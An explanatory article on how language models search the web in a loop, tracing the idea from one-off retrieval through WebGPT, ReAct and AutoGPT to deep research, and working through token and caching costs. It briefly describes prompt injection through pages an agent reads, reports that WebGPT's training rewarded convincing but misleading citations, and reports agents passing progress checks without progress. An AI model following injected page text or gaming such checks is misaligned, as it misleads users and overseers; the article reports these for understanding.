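# Language models that search the web in a loop: how they work, why they are seen as a step toward general agents, and whether they stay on task and under control

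## What does it mean for a language model to search in a loop?

A search agent is a language model connected to software that lets it search the web many times before it answers a question. The model writes a query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query, until it has enough for an answer or reaches a limit. Researchers call this process a search loop, or agentic search. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer products that work this way. In the longest runs, the model reads hundreds of web pages within minutes to tens of minutes, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

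### Models, contexts and tool calls

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across a large body of writing, then train it further to follow requests and answer questions. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely it is to produce any given continuation. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, the AI company Anthropic's family of models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

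A model writes its next words using only what is in its weights and its context. The context is the text the model can read: the user's question, any standing instructions, what the model has written so far, and what other software has given it. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the limit for current Claude models as one million tokens, which is roughly the length of *War and Peace*. Search results count toward that limit, and accuracy and recall fall as the context grows. OpenAI caps the context for its web search at 128,000 tokens, even for models that can hold more.

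A model produces only text and, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "never runs anything on its own." To search, it writes a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format. Software around the model, called the harness, executes the command, puts the result into the context, and decides what stays there. In an example in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model looks up when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. It calls the search tool with the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the search and return a Wikipedia page, and the model writes the date with a citation to that page.

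### Fetching documents once

The simplest way to give a language model outside documents is to have a separate program choose them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, a program scored the passages against the question's wording and picked the best matches. A language model then wrote its answer with those passages added to its input. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system got 44.5% right, compared with 34.5% for a far larger model that answered from its weights alone.

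This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It has many later variants, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes the traditional form as retrieving once and generating once. In this form, the system uses the user's question as the query and can't revise it after reading the retrieved passages. If the passages aren't relevant, the model has to answer from them anyway or rely on what it learned in training.

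### The loop, step by step

OpenAI's WebGPT of 2021 was an early system in which the model itself decided what to look up. A recent formal description comes from Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, who reduce the loop to three possible actions:

$$A_{\text{search}} = \{\text{web\_search},\ \text{web\_fetch},\ \text{stop}\}$$

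Write $q$ for the user's question and number the steps of the run $t = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. At step $t$ the agent holds a history

$$h_t = (q,\ o_{1:t},\ a_{1:t-1})$$

in which $a_{1:t-1}$ stands for all the actions it took before this step and $o_{1:t}$ for all the observations it has received up to now. An observation is whatever the environment returns. The observations outnumber the actions by one because the agent sees something (possibly nothing more than the question) before it first acts. After that, $o_t$ is the result of action $a_{t-1}$.

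From this history the agent chooses its next action, $a_t$:

- With `web_search` it submits a search query $u_t$. The search engine returns a ranked list $R_t = \{(\text{title}_i, \text{url}_i, \text{snippet}_i)\}_{i=1}^{k}$, that is, the top $k$ results, each with its title, its web address and a short extract.
- With `web_fetch` it submits an address and receives $c(\text{url})$, the content of that page.
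- With `stop` it ends the run and gives an answer $\hat{y}$ together with $E_T$, the set of evidence it has gathered by the final step $T$. The hat on the $y$ is the usual mark of an estimate: the answer may be wrong.

After a search or a fetch, the result joins the history, so that $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, and the agent chooses its next action. The run ends after a finite number of steps, often because the model stops, but the harness can also set a limit. For example, a developer who uses Anthropic's search tool can cap the number of searches, and failed searches count toward the cap. The full record of a run, including any reasoning the model writes between actions, is called its trajectory.

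Commercial products add to this minimal set. OpenAI's tool has an action for finding a passage within a page. With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model can write a short program to filter the results, so that only the extract its code selects enters its context.

The letters $q$ and $u_t$ are worth keeping apart, because the difference between them is what sets the loop apart from RAG. In one-off retrieval the query is $q$, or something computed from $q$ alone. In the loop the query depends on $h_t$, which contains every result so far. Researchers often write this as

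$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$, the policy, gives the probability of each possible next action for a model with weights $\theta$. What the agent has read determines what it asks next, though only in this statistical sense: two runs with identical histories can still part ways.

*ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must find a basketball player who entered the league in the same 1996 draft as Kobe Bryant, later rejoined the team that first picked him, and then won the MVP award two seasons in a row. The agent starts with Bryant, opens a page, and learns that he won the award only once. Its second query leaves out Bryant's name and adds "returned to original team". That leads to a page on Allen Iverson, who returned to Philadelphia but also won the award only once. The third query adds "point guard", which narrows the search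 toward the correct answer, Steve Nash. A single search for the original question could easily have returned mostly pages about Bryant, because the question names him.

Without the page on Iverson, the agent would have had no reason to phrase its third query that way. Because its searches depend on what it has already read, anyone who can change a page it reads early in a run can change the searches that follow. Luo and colleagues highlight this feedback from reading to planning. It gives attackers one opening for prompt injection, which means planting text in a page to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

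### Search agents and their neighbours

The comparison below largely follows one by Luo and colleagues. A deep research system is a search agent that runs for minutes or longer and writes a cited report. A web agent operates websites for the user, for instance by filling in forms or buying things.

| | Who writes the query | Rounds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot retrieval (RAG) | The user: the question is the query | One | Short answer |
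| Search agent | The model | Several, each dependent on earlier results | Short answer with citations |
| Deep research system | The model, sometimes split into a planner and sub-agents | Tens to hundreds | Long report with citations |
| Web agent | The model | As many as the task's actions require | Actions with side effects, such as a purchase |

The number of searches varies with the question. Anthropic gives one to three as typical for looking up a single fact and ten or more for comparing several things.

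Search agents and deep research systems are not clearly distinct. Yu and colleagues give both the same three actions. In their account, the two differ at the end of the run, when a deep research system turns its pool of documents $\mathcal{D}$ into a report $r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D})$, and so has to reconcile sources that disagree as well as find them. Products have made the distinction even less clear. An earlier version of OpenAI's documentation listed deep research as a separate type of search alongside quick lookups and agentic search. The current version recommends the general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra, with increased reasoning effort, for long reports. But Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, describes deep research as a distinct mode with its own model.

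The more important difference is that a web agent's actions have side effects, meaning lasting changes outside the model, such as a placed order or an altered record. A search agent in the strict sense only reads. However, Luo and colleagues point out that recent products have begun to connect research with tools that send emails, fill in forms and write code.

### Why this is not self-training

A search agent gains information during a run, usually without any change to the model's weights. In the formula $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$, the history $h_t$ grows at every step while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. If a new run starts with an empty context, the model has no trace of the old one unless the harness saved some notes and puts them back. Developers do train models to search, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many tasks and training makes the behaviour that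 scored well more likely, but this usually happens before release. *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives cost and complexity as the reason why most agents in use have fixed weights, and concludes that all their adaptation must come from the input.

This kind of adaptation can improve an agent a lot. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on a stream of related tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. When the harness kept records of earlier attempts in the context, the average success rate rose from 28.8% to 49.4%, with no change to the weights. Updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. None of the tasks was web search, so the figures may not carry over to it, but they show that a large improvement in an agent's behaviour doesn't mean its weights have changed.

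Some experimental agents do train during a run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe such agents in *No Time Like the Present*. Every five steps, their software adjusted a small add-on set of weights using text from the run in progress, and it discarded the add-on when the run ended. This is a self-training loop, and its characteristic fault is that an agent that gets stuck trains on its own repetitions and becomes more firmly stuck. Making repeated text count less in training helped, with gains of up to 5.0 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. Wang, Hao and colleagues think the method mostly preserves competence the model already had.

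### Why this is not a model reading itself

A model that searches in a loop takes in new text from the web, though the process is sometimes mistaken for a closed loop, in which a model works only on its own output. In a closed loop, the changes do tend to get smaller. In the experiments of *The Mirror Loop* (2025), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly criticised and revised their own answers with nothing new to read, and their revisions shrank quickly. For GPT-4o-mini, the measured change from one version to the next fell by 59% between the opening rounds and the sixth and seventh. When the experimenters added a verification step at the third round, the answers began to change again. More change need not mean better answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites an influential finding that language models largely fail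 to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

Information theory offers a reason. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) sets it out for models that train on data they generate themselves. Let $X$ be the capability that the training aims at, $P_t$ the model's weights at round $t$, and $Q_t$ the data it generates from them. Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing $A$ reduces one's uncertainty about $B$. Since $Q_t$ comes from nothing but $P_t$ and random noise, it cannot contain anything about $X$ that $P_t$ lacks, and so

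$$I(P_{t+1};X) \le I(P_t, Q_t;X) = I(P_t;X)$$

The same reasoning applies to a model's context as to its training. A model that adds only its own words to the context cannot increase the total information about the answer in its weights and context. A web page can add information because its content does not come from the model. The model may still need to reason at length to work out an answer that its context already implies, and a page can introduce a falsehood as easily as a fact.

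*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) distinguished thoughts, which go into the model's context and bring nothing back, from actions such as a Wikipedia lookup, which bring back an observation. An early experiment in the paper compared a model that could only think with the same model given lookups, on questions that required facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. Among 50 failures examined from each, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% without lookups and none with them. Yet the model with lookups scored slightly lower overall, 27.4% against 29.4%. It made more reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating steps, and 23% of its failures resulted from searches that found nothing useful.

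Searching in a loop lets a model keep taking in outside information, but later searches can return less that is new. In the *ITER* study, Chen and colleagues analysed 26,482 trajectories of one search agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch. Each search returned ten documents. At the second search, an average of 7.6 of them had not appeared earlier in the run, but from the eighth search onward the average was only 3.9. Successive queries were similar, and more than half of the documents the agent had already opened appeared again in later results, usually near the top.

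## How did one-off retrieval become a loop that the model steers?

In 2020, the model made none of the decisions in a search. The search loop developed over about five years, as researchers and companies gradually let the model decide how to word the query, which pages to open, what to keep from them, when to stop, and eventually how to plan the whole task.

### One retrieval for each input

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a language model together with a retriever, the component that picks documents (in this case from Wikipedia). The model practised on sentences with words blanked out. If $x$ is the sentence, $y$ the missing text and $z$ a document, the system's chance of filling the blank correctly is

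$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the retriever picks document $z$, and $p(y \mid z, x)$ is the probability that the model gets the answer right after reading it. Nobody told the retriever which documents were relevant. Instead, each training step pushed a document's relevance score up or down by an amount

$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x)$$

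which is positive when $z$ makes the right answer more likely than the retriever's picks do on average. In an example from Guu and colleagues, a passage about the pyramidion should gain because it helps to complete "the ___ at the top of the pyramid".

RAG, from the same year, used a similar sum over documents but could write free-form answers. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the answer to a Natural Questions question, RAG still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. In both systems, the input served as the query. Guu and colleagues came closest to offering a choice about whether to use outside knowledge, by adding an empty document to the candidates for blanks that didn't need any.

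### Sequences of queries

People don't usually stop at one query. In *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents*, Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues (2021) cite a study of a million queries to the Excite search engine, in which users averaged 3.27 queries for each thing they wanted to know. Adolphs and colleagues set out to train agents that would also refine a query after seeing its results.

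The researchers had no recordings of expert searchers to learn from, so they wrote software to generate practice sessions from questions with known answers. One session starts with the query "who won season 2 great british baking show". The results are about *The Great American Baking Show*, because the British programme is called *The Great British Bake Off*. The software then gives extra weight to the word "final", which brings up the British show but the wrong series. Next it requires "bake" in the title, and then "2", which leads to series 2 and its winner, Joanne Wheatley.

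One agent learned by imitating such sessions, and another learned from scratch by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learner did better than a single search with the same engine, and the imitator did better still. Both could refine a query only by adding a term or an operator, so neither could drop a misleading word, whereas the agent in the Steve Nash example left out Kobe Bryant's name.

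Facebook's dialogue model of the same year could write free-form search queries, but it didn't search in a loop. The model, described in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021), had two separately trained components. The first wrote a Bing query based on the conversation. The second received the resulting documents, followed by the conversation, and wrote the reply. The first component never received the search results, so it could not try another query. For training data, Komeili and colleagues paired people up for 9,633 conversations in which one partner could use a search engine. Those partners searched on about 85% of their turns and averaged 1.19 queries on those turns, so one search is usually enough for small talk about someone's interests.

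### WebGPT: a browser for a language model

In December 2021 OpenAI described a system that put far more of the process under the model's control. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, in *WebGPT*, gave GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, a text-only web browser. They left the ranking of pages to Bing and concentrated on teaching the model to use a search engine as a person would. At each step the model had to write one of these commands:

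| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Clicked on link | Opens the link with a given number |
| Find in page | Scrolls to the next place where some text occurs |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the current page as a reference |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up | Moves one, two or three screens |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
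| End: Answer | Stops browsing and moves on to the answer |
| End: Nonsense, End: Controversial | Stops browsing and gives no answer |

Any text other than a valid command had no effect but still counted toward the 100-action limit. The model had no command for filling in a form or editing a page, so Nakano and colleagues thought live web access posed little risk in this case.

GPT-3's context was too small to hold dozens of web pages, so at each step the software gave WebGPT a fresh context with a written summary of the run so far: the question, the saved quotes, the past actions, the visible part of the current page and the number of actions left. For the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?", one summary shows that the model had searched, opened a page called "Gifts From Crows", quoted a sentence and gone back to the results, with 96 actions left. In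 the notation of the formal loop, the model chose $a_t$ from a summary of the history $h_t$ rather than from $h_t$ itself.

The summary was the model's only memory of earlier steps. If it left a page without quoting anything, it lost that page's content. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the quotes, which it alone had chosen, and wrote its answer from them.

### How OpenAI trained it

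GPT-3 could not use the browser without further training, because its training data did not include the commands. OpenAI hired contractors to answer questions with the same browser and collected about 6,000 of these demonstrations. It also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a contractor read two answers to the same question, with their references, and chose the better one. Nearly all the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A demonstration took 15 minutes on average and a comparison took 10, which adds up to roughly 5,000 hours of work, about half of it done by five people.

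Nakano and colleagues used the data in four ways:

- In behaviour cloning, they trained GPT-3 to issue the commands that the contractors had issued.
- In reward modelling, they trained a second model to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts people's preferences.
- In reinforcement learning, they adjusted the cloned model so that its answers would score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.
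- In rejection sampling, also known as best-of-$n$, they had the model answer a question 4, 16 or 64 times and kept the answer with the highest score.

The scores work like chess ratings. The reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so a lead of one point means a preference of about 73%.

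Choosing the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning. Compared with the cloned model's answers, people preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the reinforcement-learning model's answers 58% of the time. Combining the methods was hardly better than using best-of-64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons, though they did not test them separately. Sixty-four attempts use far more computation than one. The web is also unpredictable, and a model that makes many attempts can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which visits were useful, while a single run must choose each query before its results are known. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from cloned and best-of-$n$ models, and reinforcement learning can push a model toward unfamiliar answers that the reward model scores too highly. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's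 behaviour less varied, so further attempts add less.

### What WebGPT achieved, and what its training rewarded

People preferred answers from the best version of WebGPT to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison with the demonstrators because both sides gave references and had the same goal. For the Reddit comparison, they removed WebGPT's references, and new contractors judged the answers with minimal instructions. The browser blocked Reddit so that the model could not copy an answer from there.

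WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. That was better than GPT-3 without a browser but worse than people. For a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT's answer was that you might cut yourself, while GPT-3's was that you would have seven years of bad luck. But with a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3's response to about half of the questions was "I have no comment", while WebGPT almost always gave an answer, sometimes based on a poor source. One of its answers was that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought."

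To keep the judging manageable, OpenAI asked contractors to check whether an answer's references supported its claims rather than research the question independently. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that this rewards a model for choosing references that look convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models. As one remedy, they proposed training models to look for evidence both for and against a claim.

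### Loops without special training

Less than a year later, researchers found that a larger or newer model could search in a loop if its prompt included a few worked examples. This made the idea much easier to try.

Self-Ask, by Press and colleagues (2022), had the model break a question into smaller ones and sent each of those to Google. It addressed a weakness that Press and colleagues named the compositionality gap. A model may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, yet fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed that more recent models have the gap too. Writing out the smaller questions lets the model use each fact separately and gives the search engine simple queries.

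ReAct, also from 2022, let the model write free-form thoughts between its actions. Yao and colleagues expanded the set of possible actions from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is all of language. The model could use a thought to plan, pick out what mattered in a result, or choose a different query. Six worked examples were enough for the multi-step questions, compared with WebGPT's 6,000 demonstrations, but ReAct's tools were simpler. The model could search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in it, or finish.

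Yao and colleagues wrote that the loop without thoughts "loosely" resembled WebGPT. Adding thoughts raised the share of questions it got right from 25.7% to 27.4%. Letting the system fall back on the model's memory when a search had produced no answer within seven steps raised the score further, to 35.1%. On smaller models, ReAct was at first the worst of the four methods tested, but it became the best after training on 3,000 of its own successful trajectories. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later questioned whether ReAct's gains came from interleaving thoughts and actions. In its experiments, which used a game of household tasks and did not test search, performance depended mainly on how closely the worked examples resembled the task.

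The clearest early evidence that looping itself helps comes from IRCoT, a system that gave the model fewer choices than ReAct. Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, retrieved some paragraphs for the question, had the model write one sentence of reasoning, and used that sentence as the next query. The writing and searching continued until the model stated an answer or had written eight sentences. In their example, the question is in which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The article on the ride doesn't give the country, but the model can use it to write that Mack Rides built the ride, and a search with that sentence finds the company's location.

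Khot and colleagues compared this loop with a single retrieval, using the same search engine and the same limit of 15 paragraphs. With GPT-3, the share of needed paragraphs that the system found rose by 11 to 23 percentage points across four sets of questions. The answers improved on three of the sets but not on the fourth, probably because GPT-3 could already produce the relevant facts without searching. A small model with the loop did better than GPT-3 with a single retrieval, although GPT-3 is 58 times its size. Some older systems had also searched in several rounds, but they needed large training sets to do so, while IRCoT, like Self-Ask and ReAct, worked from a few examples in its prompt.

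### AutoGPT and the trouble with long runs

All these systems answered a question that someone had asked. AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released on March 30, 2023, took open-ended goals instead. The user described a role and up to five goals, and GPT-4 divided them into tasks, searched the web, and wrote and saved files, in principle without further help. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* describes AutoGPT's core as a modified ReAct loop, with an extra call in which the model criticised the action it had just proposed. *Auto-GPT* (Corin, April 2023) logs a run on dividing up a financial portfolio, which began with a written thought about the current state of the market and a plan to search Google.

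The internet "went wild" for AutoGPT and a similar project, BabyAGI, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). But runs often failed. AutoGPT would repeat tasks it had already done or get sidetracked. Its developers blamed the model's poor memory of its own actions, since earlier steps dropped out of GPT-4's limited context. AutoGPT also relied on its own feedback, so a mistake could go uncorrected and affect every later step. Each step required another paid call to GPT-4, at 3 cents or more per 1,000 tokens of input, so going in circles was expensive. A forum post from the time, *on autogpt*, calls the need to watch for loops easy enough to fix.

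*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a test published later that year, measured the problem with 466 questions that people find simple but that take several steps, such as looking up the enrolment in a particular clinical trial. Level 1 questions need at most about five steps and one tool, and Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and several tools. The scores below are for GPT-4 in three arrangements on the private part of the test, as listed in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024).

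| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT helped GPT-4 a little with short tasks and not at all with longer ones. GPT-4 did much better when a person chose its tools for each question, which suggests that it was weak at steering itself. Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, thought that the prompts and settings AutoGPT used with GPT-4 might also be to blame.

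*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) similarly argues that early agents in general could attempt many tasks but rarely finish them, because they had no lasting record of their progress, no way to recover from errors, and no step for checking their work.

### Search inside the model's reasoning

By 2025, developers were training models to steer the search loop. Companies had begun to sell reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Some of these, including OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could pause partway to search, read the results and continue. ReAct had relied on examples in the prompt to produce this pattern, but the newer models learned it in training, mostly through reinforcement learning. Understanding AI credits reinforcement learning with making agentic models such as o3 possible.

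WebGPT had written a few paragraphs from a handful of quotes. Deep research products used the same kind of loop to write whole reports, and the model also decided what a report should cover and how many lines of enquiry to follow. Google released one for Gemini in December 2024, which showed the user a research plan to approve or change before it started. OpenAI followed in February 2025 with deep research in ChatGPT, which was based on a version of o3 trained for browsing and took 5 to 30 minutes per report. Within days, the AI company Hugging Face published an open imitation of OpenAI's product.

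Agents' scores on GAIA have risen sharply since AutoGPT. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 2025 models on the benchmark's 165 public questions, and the best, Claude Opus 4, got 64.8% right. GPT-5 reached 62.8% in Hugging Face's harness. AutoGPT was scored on different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is far too large to come from that difference alone. Training in long reasoning can't explain the whole gap either, because GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, reached about 50%.

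### The forms in use in late 2026

Search loops are now an ordinary feature of AI products. A general-purpose model decides whether a question needs no search, one search or many.

Loops that outlast a single request have also become standard. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes two kinds that major platforms offer. One runs the same prompt at fixed intervals, which suits tasks like watching for news. In the other, the user sets a completion condition, and the agent continues until a separate, smaller model judges that the agent has met it. With WebGPT's "End" command, the agent made that decision itself. The paper focuses on agents that judge themselves, or whose judge counts any new analysis as progress. Such an agent can keep producing plans and self-checks, and pass the progress check every round, without getting closer to the goal.

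Agents can still get stuck in endless loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults, across 47 projects, that could keep an agent running indefinitely. One fault was in a sample assistant from the chip company NVIDIA. Almost all of the faults could run up unlimited charges for model calls, as AutoGPT's loops had done three years earlier.

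## What happens inside a single run?

Suppose a user asks a search agent, "The engineer of the Carrow Head lighthouse also designed a bridge. In what year did it open?" The agent has to find out who the engineer was before it can look up the bridge. The lighthouse, the bridge and the people in this example are invented.

### From question to answer

The agent first searches for "Carrow Head lighthouse engineer". The results page lists ten links with short extracts. None of the extracts names the engineer, but one from a local history site mentions that the lighthouse was built in 1871, so the agent opens that site. It names the engineer as Edwin Marsh.

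The second query, "Edwin Marsh engineer bridge", uses the new name. The top result is an encyclopedia article about a bridge builder called Edwin Marsh. The agent opens it and finds that he is the wrong man, because he was born in 1868 and was three years old when the lighthouse was built. The same results page also lists a museum's collection of drawings by an Edwin Marsh, so the agent opens that instead of searching again. The collection includes drawings of the lighthouse and a bridge at Sele, but the museum gives no opening date.

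The third query is "Sele Bridge Marsh opening year". One extract gives 1878 and another 1879. The agent opens the county's record of the bridge, which lists Marsh as the designer and shows why the dates differ. The builders finished in 1878, but the bridge opened to traffic in May 1879. The agent now has a source for each fact, so it stops and answers 1879.

The agent could also have stopped one step earlier and risked giving the wrong year. A weaker agent might have reworded its second query several times, or kept searching after it had the answer.

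The agent also had to open the encyclopedia article to learn that it was about the wrong man. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to spare small agents such detours by predicting the result of each action before it is carried out. The agent proposes several actions, and a trained model writes a likely result for each one. A second model then scores how promising the run would look with that result added. The software carries out only the highest-scoring action, and only its real result enters the context. On the GAIA questions, this raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 13.6% to 41.7%.

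### Counting the tokens

In a hypothetical run, the instructions and question take up 2,000 tokens, the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning at each step, a page of search results has 1,500 tokens, and a full web page has 8,000.

| Step | Action | What the agent learns | Tokens in the context before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: "Carrow Head lighthouse engineer" | A history site covers the lighthouse | 2,000 |
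| 2 | Open the history site | The engineer was Edwin Marsh | 3,800 |
| 3 | Search: "Edwin Marsh engineer bridge" | Two pages mention an Edwin Marsh | 12,100 |
| 4 | Open the encyclopedia article | This is a different Edwin Marsh | 13,900 |
| 5 | Open the museum's page | Marsh designed the bridge at Sele | 22,200 |
| 6 | Search: "Sele Bridge Marsh opening year" | Sources give 1878 and 1879 | 30,500 |
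| 7 | Open the county's record | The bridge opened in 1879 | 32,300 |
| | Write the answer | | 40,600 |
| | **Total processed** | | **157,400** |

The context holds 40,600 tokens at the end. The model keeps nothing in memory between steps, so the harness has to send it the whole context every time. If the model processes all of it afresh at each of the seven steps and again for the answer, it processes 157,400 tokens in total. The useless encyclopedia article accounts for 32,000 of these, because the model processes it four times.

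The total number of tokens the model processes grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If a run repeated this pattern ten times, its context would reach 388,000 tokens, which fits within the one-million-token limit of current Claude models. But the model would process about 13.7 million tokens in total, 87 times as many as in the short run.

### How caching changes the cost

Companies that sell access to models avoid most of this repeated work by caching. They store the model's computations on a stretch of text and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. In a search loop, each request is normally the previous one with new text added at the end, so nearly all of it matches. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached text at roughly a tenth of the normal rate.

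Anthropic now charges even less for re-reading text. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% cut in this price with the release of Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the successor's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, one-fortieth as much.

In the Carrow Head run, 40,600 input tokens are new and 116,800 are repeats. At Fable 5.2's prices, the input would cost $1.26 without caching. With caching, the repeats cost about 2 cents. Storing new text carries a surcharge, which Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) put at 25% for five minutes of storage on Fable 5.1. If the same surcharge applies to Fable 5.2, the new text costs 41 cents and the total is 43 cents. For the run that is ten times as long, caching would cut the input cost from about $110 to about $6.50.

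Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured the savings from caching in more than 500 runs of a research agent, using four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Costs fell by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Most of the saving came from the 10,000 tokens of instructions at the start of every request. Caching the search results as well saved little more, and with GPT-4o it slightly lengthened the wait for the first word of each response. The Carrow Head run has short instructions and long pages, so most of its saving would come from the pages.

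A small change at the start of a request can make the cache useless. If a developer puts the current time at the top of the instructions, each request begins differently and the model has to process everything again. Stored text also expires after five minutes to 24 hours. Caching lowers the price of a long context but doesn't shorten it, so the size limit still applies and the model still loses accuracy as the context fills up.

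### Keeping everything, or summarising and discarding

The simplest harness keeps everything, which works well with caching and lets the agent reuse what it found earlier. After the dead end, for example, the agent returned to a link from its second search.

Other harnesses shorten the history as they go. WebGPT did this in 2021 by keeping only the passages it had quoted. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes several newer methods. ReSum summarises the history from time to time, AgentFold condenses parts of it to different levels of detail, and IterResearch rebuilds the context at each step around a draft report. The crudest method replaces old results with placeholders, and whether this improves accuracy depends on the agent and the search engine.

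Summarising saves less money now that caching is cheap. Suppose that after step 5 the harness had replaced the three opened pages with summaries of 500 tokens each, cutting the context from 30,500 tokens to 8,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, writing the summaries would cost about 6 cents. The cache would no longer match from the first summary onward, and reprocessing the text from that point would cost another 4 cents. Each later step would save less than half a cent, so it would take more than 20 steps to recover the cost. A stronger reason to summarise is to keep a long run within the size limit and free of distracting text. However, the harness may discard a detail that the agent later turns out to need.

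### Snippets before full pages

A harness can also keep long text out of the context in the first place. This creates a conflict, because a search program matches queries more reliably against long passages, which give it more to go on, while the agent is better off with short ones. *CORE* is a harness that searches long passages and returns short extracts from them:

1. It divides every document into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens and picks the 300 that are closest in meaning to the query.
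2. It compares the query with each of these passages token by token, using lists of numbers that represent each token's meaning. If $h_i$ represents the $i$-th token of the query $q$ and $v_j$ the $j$-th token of the passage $p$, the passage's score is

$$s(q,p) = \sum_{i} \max_{j}\ h_i \cdot v_j$$

so each token of the query counts by its best match anywhere in the passage. The harness keeps the ten best passages, from different documents where possible.

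3. It cuts each of those into about 20 overlapping segments, works out the same score for each segment, and returns only the best one. This adds little work, since the token comparisons already exist.

If an extract is not enough, the agent can request up to about 1,800 tokens from the same document. When a later search finds an extract the agent has already received, the harness sends a short reference to it instead. With results of this size, the Carrow Head run would end with about 21,500 tokens in its context rather than 40,600.

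Vuong and colleagues tested *CORE* on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. They compared *CORE* with two other harnesses, using GPT-5.4 as the agent in all three.

| Harness | Correct answers | Tokens per search | Searches per question | Largest context (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.70% | 26,316 | 4.5 | 93,500 |
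| OpenResearcher | 91.45% | 3,690 | 12.1 | 35,323 |
| CORE | 94.94% | 3,365 | 16.8 | 42,732 |

The agent searched more often when results were shorter, so *CORE* used a larger context than OpenResearcher. Its advantage therefore doesn't come simply from a smaller context. With a smaller model as the agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B, *CORE* was barely ahead of OpenResearcher, at 80.12% to 79.88%.

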